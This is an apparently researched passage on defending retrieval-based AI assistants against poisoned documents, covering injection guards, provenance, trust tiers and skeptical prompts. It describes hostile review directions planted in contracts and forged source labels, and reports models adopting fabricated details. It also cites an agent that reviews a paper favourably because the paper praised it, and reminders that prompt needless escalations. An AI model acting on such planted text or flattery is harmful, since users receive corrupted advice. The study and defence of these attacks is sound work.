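In the table, the false-positive rate is the share of unaltered contracts that each guard flagged at its default setting. Recall covers the nine review directions, with the threshold reset to flag 1% of unaltered contracts. The last row is a baseline of five word patterns, which has no adjustable threshold.

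| Guard | False positives, private | False positives, public | Recall, private | Recall, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100% | 0% | 3.0% |
| deepset | 91.4% | 100% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| TestSavant | 78.6% | 78.0% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.5% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 38.0% | 31.5% |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 4.6% | 31.3% |
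| Wolf Defender | 5.0% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1.0% | 0.2% | 21.3% | 23.9% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Five word patterns | 0.3% | 0% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

No guard clearly beat the five patterns. Horizon Labs' guard caught more attacks on both sets, but only with a higher false-positive rate. The patterns flagged just two of the 683 private contracts. They also caught only two of the nine review directions, so this result is better evidence that the guards are weak than that the patterns are strong.

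Contract length makes false alarms hard to avoid. Most of the guards read a contract in pieces of about 512 tokens, typically 13 per contract. The contract counted as flagged if any piece was flagged. If errors on the pieces were independent, a guard would need a false-positive rate below 0.08% per piece to stay under 1% per contract, because 1 − 0.9992¹³ is about 0.01.

Many guards also seemed to respond more to an instruction's style than to its purpose. Adding a stock attack phrase sharply raised the scores of most guards whose scores had room to rise. Seven of the 11 gave lower scores to instructions that named an AI system than to the same instructions addressed to "you", although a clause that instructs an AI reviewer should raise more suspicion.

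Some apparent detections were only reactions to added text. The researchers took contracts that Horizon Labs' guard had passed unaltered and added one of the two contract-style directions it could recognize. The guard then flagged 54% of them, but it also flagged 38% when the added text was a harmless control.

The guards' detection rate for scope claims was effectively zero. The few guards that flagged any did so no more often than they flagged harmless text. This is a serious gap because a scope claim is close to an ordinary false assertion. It is an untrue statement about the state of the review that leaves the reviewer to draw the wrong conclusion.

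### Using language models as the screen

Heimann and colleagues also had two general-purpose models judge the same text, using a written test based on whom an instruction addresses and what effect it would have. Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheaper model, wrongly flagged 1.67% of the private contracts and 5% of the public ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 flagged none of either. Both models distinguished altered contracts from the originals better than any guard did and detected some scope claims.

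Haiku's main weakness was that it flagged the harmless request to include the contract's date more than 80% of the time. The researchers therefore built a *cascade*, in which Haiku reads everything and Opus checks only what Haiku flags. On private contracts, the cascade caught 90% of the review directions and flagged none of the unaltered contracts or harmless requests. It cost about 0.02 cents more per contract than Haiku alone and less than a sixth as much as Opus alone. The study didn't measure how long the cascade took.

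The cascade may miss some scope claims that Haiku would catch, because Opus was stricter about what counted as one. The models' false-positive rates also seem to come from fewer contracts than the guards' rates do. Haiku's rates of 1.67% and 5% match one and three contracts out of 60, and no whole number out of 683 or 510 gives those percentages. If Opus read 60 contracts from each set, its zero false positives in 120 contracts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%.

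Heimann and colleagues left plain false assertions out of their study, such as a wrong price or date with no claim about the review. They say that catching these requires checking each answer against the text it cites. But if the wrong price is in the contract itself, the answer will match the cited text and still be wrong.

### When almost every document is good

Suppose a company receives 10,000 contracts and ten contain hostile text. A guard with 31% recall, about the best result on the public contracts, would catch three of the ten. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would also flag about 100 of the 9,990 good contracts, so only about 3% of the flagged contracts would contain hostile text.

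The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

(recall × p) / (recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

where p is the share of documents that are bad. The table applies it to the same 10,000 contracts. The cascade's false-positive rate of 0.1% is an assumption, since the study observed no false alarms but couldn't establish such a low rate.

| Screen | Recall | False-positive rate | Hostile contracts caught | Good contracts flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
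|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 31% | 1% | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| Five patterns | 22% | 0.3% | 2 | 30 | 7% |
| Cascade | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

By the rule of three, the cascade would have to screen about 3,000 good contracts without a false alarm to show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. If the rate were 1%, the cascade would flag 100 good contracts, and only 8% of its alarms would be real.

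A lawyer could review the guard's 103 alarms in about 17 hours, at ten minutes each. That might be worthwhile if a single hostile contract would cost the company a large sum. But the lawyer would find only three of the ten hostile contracts and might start dismissing alarms after the first fifty false ones. If the system blocked flagged contracts automatically, it would reject 100 good contracts along with the three hostile ones.

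### Where screening is worth its cost

Screening makes the most sense for documents that outsiders can write, especially if an embedded instruction could make an agent send money or reveal private data. For contracts from the other party, a cascade of language models looks worth its small cost. Searching for a few word patterns is also worthwhile because it takes almost no compute and rarely raises false alarms, though finding no match is very weak evidence that a document is safe.

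Filters that flag repeated passages or passages worded like questions suit large collections that strangers can edit. They are poorly suited to a hospital's guideline library, where attacks are rarer and several good passages may contain the same information. They also won't catch most honest mistakes in patient records.

For honest mistakes, a narrow check of one kind of fact usually works better than a general screen. Suppose 4% of a law firm's 5,000 old briefs cite an invented case, and a citation lookup catches 90% of those briefs while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The firm would get 180 correct alarms and 48 false ones. Checking papers against a list of retractions, or guidelines against their current versions, works similarly. These checks benefit because a higher share of the documents are bad and there is a clear test for each one.

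Heimann and colleagues recommend alerting a lawyer instead of blocking a contract automatically. If a system does hold back a document, the assistant should tell the user which one, because leaving it out could by itself make the answer wrong.

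## Recording where documents come from and tracing bad ones

Screening a document's text does little to catch a false laboratory result that looks exactly like a true one. A provenance record can show the defender that the result came from the laboratory's own system on Tuesday, or that somebody edited it on Thursday from a billing clerk's account.

### What the record holds

Suppose a hospital loads a new guideline on blood thinners into its library. A useful provenance record would contain the following.

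| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Author | Blood-clotting committee |
| Source | The hospital's guideline server |
| Version | 7, replacing 6 |
| Date | In force from March 3 |
| Changes | Dosing table reformatted |
| Approval | Chief pharmacist, March 2 |
| Hash | A string of 64 characters |

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different hash, so the hospital can detect changes by recomputing the hash later and comparing it with the recorded one. The recorded hash must be stored where people who edit the documents can't change it, because anyone who could change both could make them match.

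A *digital signature* also links the file to whoever holds a particular key. The committee keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Its software computes the guideline's hash and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits this exact file, and the check fails if someone has changed a dose since the file was signed.

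In a RAG system, each passage needs its own hash, along with the identifier and version of its source document. Without these, the assistant may keep using a passage from version 6 of a document long after version 7 has replaced it.

Hashes detect small changes that similarity scores miss. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, altered amounts in passages about US taxes and benefits and compared each passage's vectors before and after. When a tax deduction was changed from $15,000 to $65,000, the two vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.9998. None of the 174 changes moved the vector past a detection threshold of 0.05, and only one to three moved it past a threshold of 0.02.

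### A genuine document can still be wrong

A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed the text, but the text may still be false. A tired doctor can sign a note that omits an allergy, or sign an AI scribe's draft that contains a made-up detail.

Patil points out that an employee with a valid signing key can change a number in a document and sign it again. A defense that checks only signatures works no better against such an employee than no defense.

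Patil's method extracts each amount and what it refers to, such as the standard deduction for a single filer, then looks for the same item in other documents. It caught all 430 altered values in a test built from US tax publications, while defenses based on vectors missed 79% to 90% of them. But without a second source, the method can only mark a value as unverified. It also relies on 120 patterns written for government text, so a hospital would have to write its own.

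### Systems that already exist

Medicine, law, science and the media each have a system that records part of a document's history.

| System | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FHIR Provenance, part of a standard for exchanging health records | Who created or changed an entry, when, from what source, sometimes with a signature | Usually the origin of a sentence copied into a free-text note |
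| Legal citators, such as Shepard's and KeyCite | How later courts treated a judgment | Whether a memo describes the judgment correctly |
| Retraction databases, such as Retraction Watch | Which papers journals have withdrawn, and often why | Wrong papers that nobody has retracted |
| C2PA content credentials, signed data attached mainly to images, video and audio | Which device or software made a file, and recorded edits | Whether the content is true, and files that have lost their credentials |

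FHIR comes closest to the record a hospital assistant needs, but it works best for separate entries, such as a prescription or a test result. A discharge summary may combine sentences from ten notes under a single author's name. The record will show who signed the summary, but not who first wrote a particular sentence, such as one about an allergy.

Citators and retraction databases record what happened to a document after publication. A hash can't detect this, because the file hasn't changed. The assistant's library therefore needs regular updates from these services as well as a record made when each document arrived.

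The application can show any of this information to the model as a label and let the model weigh it, or use the information to decide which documents the model receives.

### Showing source labels to the model

Labels help only if the model acts on them. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested whether models do by giving 13 of them conflicting reports from two sources. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight, no better than guessing between two options. The researchers then swapped the track records and left everything else unchanged.

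If nothing else separates the reports, the better source is right with probability

(7/8 × 1/2) / (7/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/2) = 7/8

A model that fully used this information would change its choice whenever the track records were swapped, a shift of 100 percentage points. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Identified the better source | Shift in choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
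| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All six models could identify the more reliable source when asked, but two of them almost ignored reliability when choosing which source to follow. A buyer who asks a model which of two documents is more trustworthy therefore learns little about which one it will follow. To find that out, a tester has to swap the source labels and see whether the advice changes.

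How the application presents the information also matters. In two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, restating the track records and other facts in plain prose raised the shift from 1.0 to 25.6 points in one and from 4.6 to 13.6 in the other. Putting the same facts in a structured list made little further difference, but adding a rule about how to weigh evidence raised the shift to about 65 points in both. In a smaller Qwen model, the shift stayed below 1 point throughout. When instead given a trusted record that settled the question, all three models answered correctly every time, so it is better to retrieve the authoritative document than to help a model choose between weaker ones.

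Models also respond to how official a source sounds. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting information about a fictional person, place or product. Eleven preferred information from government agencies and newspapers to information from individuals and social media users. The researchers had invented all the agencies and newspapers, so the preference came from the type of name rather than any real institution's record.

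Repetition reversed this preference. When the social media table appeared twice and the government table once, all 13 models favored the social media version, even if both copies came from the same user. But when the researchers listed two social media users above a single copy of the table, the models still favored the government version. The study tested models from 2024 and 2025 on multiple-choice questions, so newer ones may do better. Still, a hospital whose notes contain several copies of an old error shouldn't expect one correctly labeled laboratory result to outweigh them.

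Attackers can also write labels, since a line saying that a passage comes from the chief pharmacist is only text. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) compares such labels to email headers, which anyone can forge. It found that attacks with realistic forged labels succeeded more often, even when the developer's prompt declared all incoming content untrusted. The application should therefore create labels from its own records and remove any text in the document that imitates them.

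Labels are still worth having. The models that missed many changes to guidelines usually noticed when a guideline was labeled "archived", and labels also help the person who reads the answer. But labels are weak protection when a wrong choice could injure someone.

### Enforcing trust levels outside the model

The stronger approach is to have ordinary software decide which sources the model may use for each kind of question. Because the software enforces these limits, text that manipulates the model can't remove them.

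*RAG Poisoning and Document Trust Tiers*, a Security for Legal SaaS lesson for companies that build legal software, proposes four levels of trust for documents. Documents by the firm's own lawyers rank highest, then documents from verified clients, then authenticated outside sources such as court filings, and finally unverified web pages. The system stores each level in a separate collection and never returns web pages alongside the firm's own documents.

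The separation is useful, but the ranking is questionable. It puts an unchecked old brief above a statute from an official database, even though old briefs were the imaginary law firm's most worrying source. It also gives each document one level for every purpose, but a patient's account is excellent evidence of what they took this morning and poor evidence of the maximum safe dose.

A better scheme sets the trust level by the kind of fact. A hospital might use rules like these.

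| Fact in the advice | Sources that may support it |
|---|---|
| Maximum dose of a drug | The current approved drug guide only |
| Kidney function | Results direct from the laboratory system |
| Medicines the patient takes now | Pharmacy records, recent notes, the patient |
| A possible allergy | Any source |
| Removal of a recorded allergy | An entry signed by a clinician after review |

The last two rows differ on purpose because a false allergy record usually leads to a less convenient drug, while a missing one can kill the patient. Almost anyone should therefore be able to add an allergy warning, but very few people should be able to remove one.

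When a nurse asks about a dose, the software looks up the limit only in the approved drug guide. It can still take the patient's history from a poisoned discharge note, but it won't retrieve the note as a source for the dose. If the guide has no answer, the software should report that instead of searching the web.

He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested a simple rule of this kind, a filter that accepted text only from documents on an approved list with recorded hashes. The assistant answered questions from UK government guidance on building regulations. Without the filter, and with five false passages planted for each of 150 questions, it gave the attacker's value for 33 of them (22%). The filter blocked planted documents without having to judge their content. In the setup used, it caused no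 measurable loss of accuracy on an unpoisoned library, but in another setup accuracy fell by 32 points.

A filter like this also blocks genuine documents that nobody has registered. To measure the effect, He left a real amendment off the approved list. Accuracy barely changed, because the amendment's wording still reached the model in 14 of 16 cases. The system, called LightRAG, also builds a map of the people, things and rules in its documents, and the wording got through in the map's short descriptions, which carried no record of their source. Planted text reached the model the same way. An approved list therefore has to control what enters the library before the software builds anything from it, because summaries, maps and stored memories can all carry a document's content without its label.

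Someone also has to keep the list current. In a separate test by He, fake notices of an amendment appeared in all 18 answers. A filter can keep such notices out, but only a person or an official feed can confirm a real amendment and add it to the list.

### Why these rules stop actions better than false facts

Security researchers have developed stricter rules that follow data through an agent's work. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two systems of this kind. CaMeL separates the agent's plan from the outside data it reads, and Fides attaches labels for secrecy and trustworthiness and enforces them as the agent runs. A common rule is that new text gets the lowest trust level of anything used to write it:

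trust(output) = min(trust(input 1), …, trust(input n))

Suppose a web page contains an instruction to email a patient's record to an outside address. The address has a low trust level because it came from the page, and only high-trust addresses may receive records. The software therefore blocks the email even if the model follows the instruction, and nobody has to recognize the instruction as an attack.

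False facts are harder to stop because using them often breaks no rule. The assistant is supposed to base its advice on the discharge note. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews a scientific paper too favorably because the paper contains praise of its own work. The agent must read the paper to review it, so blocking the flow of text from the paper to the review would make the review impossible.

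*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, acknowledges this limit. It recommends treating the model as untrusted and checking every action before it happens, but doesn't try to solve errors such as hallucination. Software that checks actions can't easily block a wrong sentence in an answer.

The minimum rule can also be too strict. If each of five retrieved passages independently has a 90% chance of coming from a trusted source, all five will be trusted only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The other 41% of answers would get a low trust level, often because of a passage that had no effect. Tracing which input words influenced which output words would be more precise, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that models combine and rewrite what they read, which can lose the labels.

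Rules work best when the risky fact fits in a single field. For example, a company can require that the bank account for a payment come from its supplier database, never from an invoice. Then even a convincing invoice with a false account number can't redirect the money. The dose rule works the same way, but some questions, such as whether a contract is a good deal, can't be reduced to a single field.

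### Finding the passages behind a wrong answer

Some false documents will get through, and the first sign may be a user's report of a bad answer. If the system logged the passages the model read, staff can start with those. If there are only a few, staff can remove each in turn and ask the question again. But this test may miss the cause if several passages support the same error, or if similar passages just below the retrieval cutoff replace the ones removed.

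Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, built a tool called RAGOrigin that starts from the question and the wrong answer.

- *Narrow the search:* it ranks the corpus by similarity to the question and has the model answer from five passages at a time. It stops once half of the groups no longer produce the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen passages.
- *Score each passage:* it measures how similar the passage is to the question, how well the passage predicts the question's wording, and how strongly it leads a model to the wrong answer. It puts the three scores on the same scale and averages them.
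- *Divide the passages:* it sorts them into two groups by score and blames the higher-scoring group.

The researchers tested nine attacks on five question collections, with 100 wrong answers for each combination. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the good passages it examined and missed at most about 1% of the planted ones. After the researchers removed the flagged passages, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Each search took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors.

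Earlier tools were less reliable. RAGForensics uses a model to judge whether each passage supports the wrong answer. It was 97% to 98% accurate against false-answer attacks on the Natural Questions collection, but it missed 61% to 80% of the planted passages in attacks that made the system refuse to answer. ContextCite and AttriBoT, two general methods for linking an answer to its context, were 53% to 76% accurate on the same collection.

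These results assume that a planted document caused the error. RAGOrigin sorts passages into two groups and always labels one as the cause, so it could flag passages that didn't cause the error if the model made the mistake on its own. Staff should first ask the model the question without documents, as in the no-document arm of the earlier test. The researchers also tested only deliberate attacks. An outdated guideline wasn't written to match one question, so two of the three scores would probably be less helpful for tracing it.

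Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for trouble before the model answers. Their tool, TRACE, measures how much a tiny change to each token's vector would alter the model's probability of starting an answer:

influence of token i = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖, with the gradient taken at token i

Here x is the text the model reads and y is a fixed opening phrase for an answer. TRACE raises an alarm if the same influential words keep appearing in several passages. Those words revealed the answer the attacker wanted about 90% of the time on two question sets and more than 70% of the time on a third.

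At a balanced setting, TRACE caught 88% of the poisoned sets of passages and raised false alarms on 13% of the clean ones. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% when at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, although that figure comes from only 17 questions on three models. As with TrustRAG, agreement among good sources can look like an attack. TRACE would miss a single false passage, because it relies on the same words appearing in several passages. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which rules out most commercial models.

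For an ordinary hospital or law firm, a complete log is probably a better first investment than either tool. For each answer, it should store the question, the time, the user, the model version, and the identifier, version and hash of every passage the model received. The log will contain private information, so it needs the same protection as the records themselves.

### Withdrawing a bad guideline

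In the blood-thinner guideline example, which uses invented numbers, someone reformatting the dosing table for version 7 deletes the row that lowers the dose for patients with poor kidney function. The committee doesn't notice, the chief pharmacist approves the new version, and every signature is valid. Two weeks later, a ward pharmacist questions an answer that recommended a full dose for a patient with failing kidneys.

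The librarian sees in the log that the model read a passage from version 7, and finds the missing row by comparing that version with version 6. The librarian then withdraws version 7 and loads a corrected version 8. The assistant may still have the faulty text in stored passages, a backup index or saved memories, so removing the main copy isn't enough. The librarian adds version 7's hash to a block list so that nobody can load the same file again. A copy with even one extra space would have a different hash, so staff also search for the faulty table's text. They then repeat the pharmacist's question to confirm that the answer has changed.

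The next job is to find everyone who received advice based on the faulty version.

| Answers | Number |
|---|---|
| All answers in the two weeks, at 10,000 a day | 140,000 |
| Answers for which the model read version 7 | 420 |
| Answers that changed when staff repeated the question with version 8 | 60 |
| Changed answers that someone had copied into a patient's record | 25 |

Pharmacists should start with the 60 answers that changed. At five minutes each, this takes five hours, instead of 35 hours for all 420. They can't ignore the other 360, because answers vary between runs and a dangerous one may have come out the same by chance. If they checked a random 60 of the 360 and found no errors, the error rate could still be about 5% by the rule of three, or 18 answers. For a drug that can cause fatal bleeding, they should read all 420 answers.

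Each affected patient's doctor needs a direct warning with the original answer, the correction and the date. The 25 answers copied into patients' records need correcting there, as do any later notes or AI summaries that repeated them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* recommends version history, expiry dates and rollback for agents' memories, but warns that removal becomes harder once one agent has passed a memory to another. A hospital with no log would have to search all 140,000 answers for the drug's name and guess which ones relied on version 7.

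The log covers only the assistant's answers. Some doctors will have opened version 7 and read the table themselves, so the hospital must also warn everyone who prescribes the drug.

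## Prompts that make the model doubt its documents

Screens and provenance rules will miss some false documents, and staff usually trace a bad one only after the model has read it. A prompt telling the model to be skeptical of its documents is meant for these cases. It takes a sentence or two in the developer's instructions and costs almost nothing to run. But it may also make the model doubt true documents, and the best-known experiment didn't measure that.

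### One false detail in 300 cases

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, created 300 simulated patient cases, which physicians validated. Each contained one fabricated detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test, physical sign or disease. Each case had a short and a long version with the same medical content.

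The researchers collected 5,400 answers from six models under three settings. The first was the default, and the second added a warning. The third set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token.

The warning was a single line reminding the model that the information provided might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. An answer failed if it endorsed the false detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid, and passed if it expressed uncertainty, questioned the detail or left it out, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025).

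| Setting | Average of six models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 66% failed | 53% failed |
| With the warning | 44% failed | 23% failed |

The warning cut failures by a third on average and by more than half for GPT-4o, the best of the six models. The worst, a distilled version of DeepSeek, failed more than 80% of the time under the default setting.

Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference. This isn't surprising, because a lower temperature only makes a model's replies more consistent. If the most probable reply to an invented syndrome is a confident explanation of it, a model at temperature 0 will give that explanation every time.

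The experiment had no condition with accurate documents, so a model that questioned every unusual detail would have scored perfectly. Some passing answers left out the false detail without saying so.

The 22-point improvement may not apply to ordinary errors in documents. The false details were in the user's message, and they were names that a model could have recognized as unfamiliar. A general reminder probably helps less with a wrong potassium value or a deleted drug warning, because these errors look normal.

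### GPT-5 needed the warning more

Some of the same researchers repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the fabrication in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single warning prompt cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. GPT-5's two rates match 195 and 23 failures out of 300. If that was the number of runs, the 95% interval for the lower rate is about 5% to 11%.

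GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without a warning but failed only a third as often with one, possibly because it follows instructions more closely, including an instruction to be careful. A hospital that planned to use a warning but compared the two models without it would have picked the wrong one.

False details in questions also caused most of the dangerous errors in the orthodontic audit described earlier. Allaf and Ozcan asked five models the same 100 questions, 45 of which mentioned something nonexistent. They found treatment-changing errors in 26.7% of the answers to those 45 questions (60 errors) and in 1.8% of the answers to the others (5 errors).

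A law firm or an investment company can't assume that medical results apply to its own work. To test its own field, it could start with the questions in *AdversaRiskQA* (2026), which cover health, finance and law, and run them with and without a warning in the prompt. Each question contains a false statement after a confident opening.

### Telling the model to verify or escalate

A warning can also tell the model what to do when something seems wrong. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Mount Sinai study of such reminders, published in September 2026. The team tested 20 openly available models on 601 cases, including 100 based on real hospital records. In each case, someone asked for something unsafe, and the model chose among harmful and safe actions. The reminders cut harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

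The danger in this study came from a request, not a false document, so the 6.5-point drop doesn't estimate the effect on adoption. But the reminders are useful examples. Omar's *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, the supplement to what appears to be an earlier version of the study, describes three. One told the model to stop, verify or escalate if an action conflicted with policy or law. Another told it to choose the action with less immediate risk to the patient and a plan that others could review. The third told it not to act on undocumented or ambiguous instructions.

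The supplement also gives counts that show a drawback. The table covers requests made without added pressure (for example, an order from a senior clinician).

| The model's choice | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 9.6% | 6.6% |
| Safe action without escalation | 61.6% | 51.1% |
| Safe action with escalation | 28.8% | 42.4% |

The reminder lowered harmful choices by 3 points but raised escalations by nearly 14. The models made between four and five extra escalations for each harmful choice avoided, mostly in cases they would have handled safely anyway. A hospital might accept that trade for opioid prescriptions but not for every routine request, because a senior doctor who receives many needless escalations may stop reading them closely.

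These rates are lower than the published ones, probably because the counts fit only the 501 synthetic cases. When a senior clinician had ordered the unsafe action, the reminder cut harmful choices from 11.5% to 7.5%, below the 9.6% for models given neither an order nor a reminder.

Nordqvist reports that in 80.4% of the groups of ten repeated runs, all ten answers were of the same type. Some of the other groups included both safe and harmful choices, so one good answer is weak evidence that a reminder works.

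### Four kinds of skeptical prompt

Developers can ask for doubt in several ways, and each works only if the model notices a particular kind of problem.

| Instruction | Best suited to | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The information may be wrong | Invented terms and strange advice | Plausible but wrong values |
| Check each claim against your own knowledge | Errors that contradict textbooks | Wrong facts about one patient or company |
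| Report conflicts between documents | Two sources that openly disagree | Deletions, and errors with no second source |
| Decline if the evidence is insufficient | Missing records or provisions | A false document that looks complete |

The general warning did much worse in *When Context Misleads* (2026) than in the test with invented medical details. The prompt told models to put the correct answer first and to be skeptical of context that might be misleading. False context still misled them, even though they could produce many of the correct answers from memory. One likely reason for the difference is that a model could pass the medical test by expressing doubt or saying nothing about the false detail, but here it had to give the right answer.

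Asking a model to check claims against its own knowledge is more demanding. *When Context Misleads* also examined methods that compare an answer from memory with an answer from the document, or weigh the model's confidence in each. These often did better than ordinary RAG when the document was false. But some substantially lowered accuracy when the document was right, while others kept that accuracy but were still easy to mislead. InstructRAG, a similar method, was also only a partial defense in the benchmark of 13 attacks.

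An instruction to report conflicts is also weak because models often fail to detect them, as the sham-guideline experiment showed. Ordinary software that compares two versions line by line would find a deleted sentence every time. The application could run that comparison first and give the model a list of the differences, so the model would only have to judge which version is right.

Telling a model that it may decline to answer helps when information is missing and the model can detect that, as GPT-4o usually could in the fire-safety test. A convincing falsehood doesn't look like missing information, and a model misled by one may be too confident to decline.

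A warning to doubt the context can conflict with the rest of the prompt. LlamaIndex's default prompt, for example, tells the model not to use prior knowledge, so a developer should rewrite it before adding such a warning. Even then, the model may follow a forged document, as usually happened in the EU-law test, where the prompt warned about misleading details.

### Training a model to weigh its context

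Since prompts are unreliable, some researchers try to train the model to judge which documents to trust. A common method is preference training, in which the developer gives the model two answers to the same prompt and adjusts it to favor the better one.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) applied this method to two small models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. It tested each question with correct context, misleading context, irrelevant context and no context. This is close to the four-arm test, but with irrelevant context in place of the arm that supplies both documents.

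The researchers then tested the trained models on three outside collections not used in training. Two contained altered school mathematics problems, and the third tested whether a model repeats a user's mistaken belief. For both models, the new method matched or beat the untrained model and two other training methods on all four accuracy measures. According to the paper, the models had learned when to rely on context rather than simply to ignore it.

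The same evaluation included larger models without this training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of them.

| Model | Clean question | Correct context | Irrelevant context | Misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1.8 | 93.3 | 98.1 | 93.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9 | 98.8 | 96.7 | 84.5 |

The two models scored within one point of each other with correct context, but Gemini scored almost 28 points higher with misleading context. This suggests that a model can resist false context without also rejecting true context. That is encouraging, but a model can often discover that the context is wrong by solving a mathematics problem itself, and it can't check a fact about one patient that way.

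Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can also change how the model handles a conflict between memory and evidence. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, hedge between the two, like the text they were trained on. Reinforcement learning made the models choose instead, and they followed the evidence when they should have.

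How readily a model doubts its documents depends heavily on the problems it was trained on. If every document in those problems is true, trusting the document always earns the reward, so training never favors doubt. If too many are false, the model may learn to dismiss good documents. A hospital can't inspect a commercial model's training problems, so it has to measure for itself how often the model trusts false documents and how often it dismisses good ones.

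Model developers' published rules only partly settle how a model should treat its documents. OpenAI's rule about instructions in tool outputs covers whom the model should obey, but not how far it should believe a price from a supplier database or a dose from a discharge note. The application's developer has to decide that for each source and can put the decision in the prompt. For example, the prompt might tell the model to accept potassium values that come directly from the laboratory system but to treat a medication list in an old note as unconfirmed.

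### When doubt falls on true documents

A model that treats invented details as unreliable because they are missing from its training data would do the same with a drug approved last month, a newly named disease or a laboratory test introduced this year. A hospital most needs the model to rely on the documents for recent developments like these.

In the German-law test, supplying the version in force roughly doubled GPT-5.1's accuracy on provisions that had changed after its training. A prompt that made the model rely on its training instead of the supplied text could undo that gain. The resulting errors would be hard to notice, because the outdated answers were once correct and still sound right.

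Unusual facts about patients carry a similar risk. Someone who has taken opioids for years may be on a dose that would be dangerous for a new patient. If the model treats the recorded dose as a typing error and recommends a typical dose, the patient could go into withdrawal. The application could prevent this by checking the dose against the pharmacy's records.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of prompting models to doubt their documents. Groups of three AI agents debated a question and then chose an answer by voting or consensus. In some debates, one or all of the agents had received a false passage. In others, they had received a relevant true passage or nothing. The researchers then added one sentence telling the agents that the extra information might be unreliable.

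When all three agents had the false passage, the sentence clearly raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The largest gains were 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus. When only one agent had the false passage, the sentence helped only in the few combinations where the other two agents didn't already decide the outcome, adding 6 to 10 points.

When the model was given a true passage or none, adding the sentence changed accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3, and none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. A true loss of 2 points could easily go undetected in such results, and when nearly all documents are true, that loss can outweigh the whole benefit of the sentence. The paper therefore goes too far, at least for a hospital, when it concludes from the lack of a measurable loss that developers can add the sentence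 without knowing whether the context is reliable.

The researchers also tried adding an agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but didn't improve accuracy, so the single-sentence prompt worked better and took less compute.

### Working out the break-even point

Let f be the share of documents that are false, a the cut in the adoption rate, and r the rise in the over-rejection rate. Let h be how many times more harmful it is to adopt a falsehood than to reject a true document. The prompt does more good than harm when

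f × a × h > (1 − f) × r

The two sides are equal when

f = r / (r + h × a)

In the 300-case study, the cut was 22 points, so a = 0.22. The study doesn't report r, and nobody has measured h, so r = 0.02 (a rise of 2 points) and h = 10 are assumptions. The break-even share is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.22), or about 8%, if the two errors are equally harmful, and 0.02 / (0.02 + 2.2), or about 0.9%, if adopting a falsehood is ten times as harmful.

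Other values move the answer a long way.

| Cut in adoption | Rise in over-rejection | Break-even, equal harm | Break-even, ten times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 points, the six-model average | 2 points, assumed | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 57 points, GPT-5 | 2 points, assumed | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| 22 points | 6 points, the largest loss in the debates | 21.4% | 2.7% |
| 22 points | 0.2 points, assumed | 0.9% | 0.09% |

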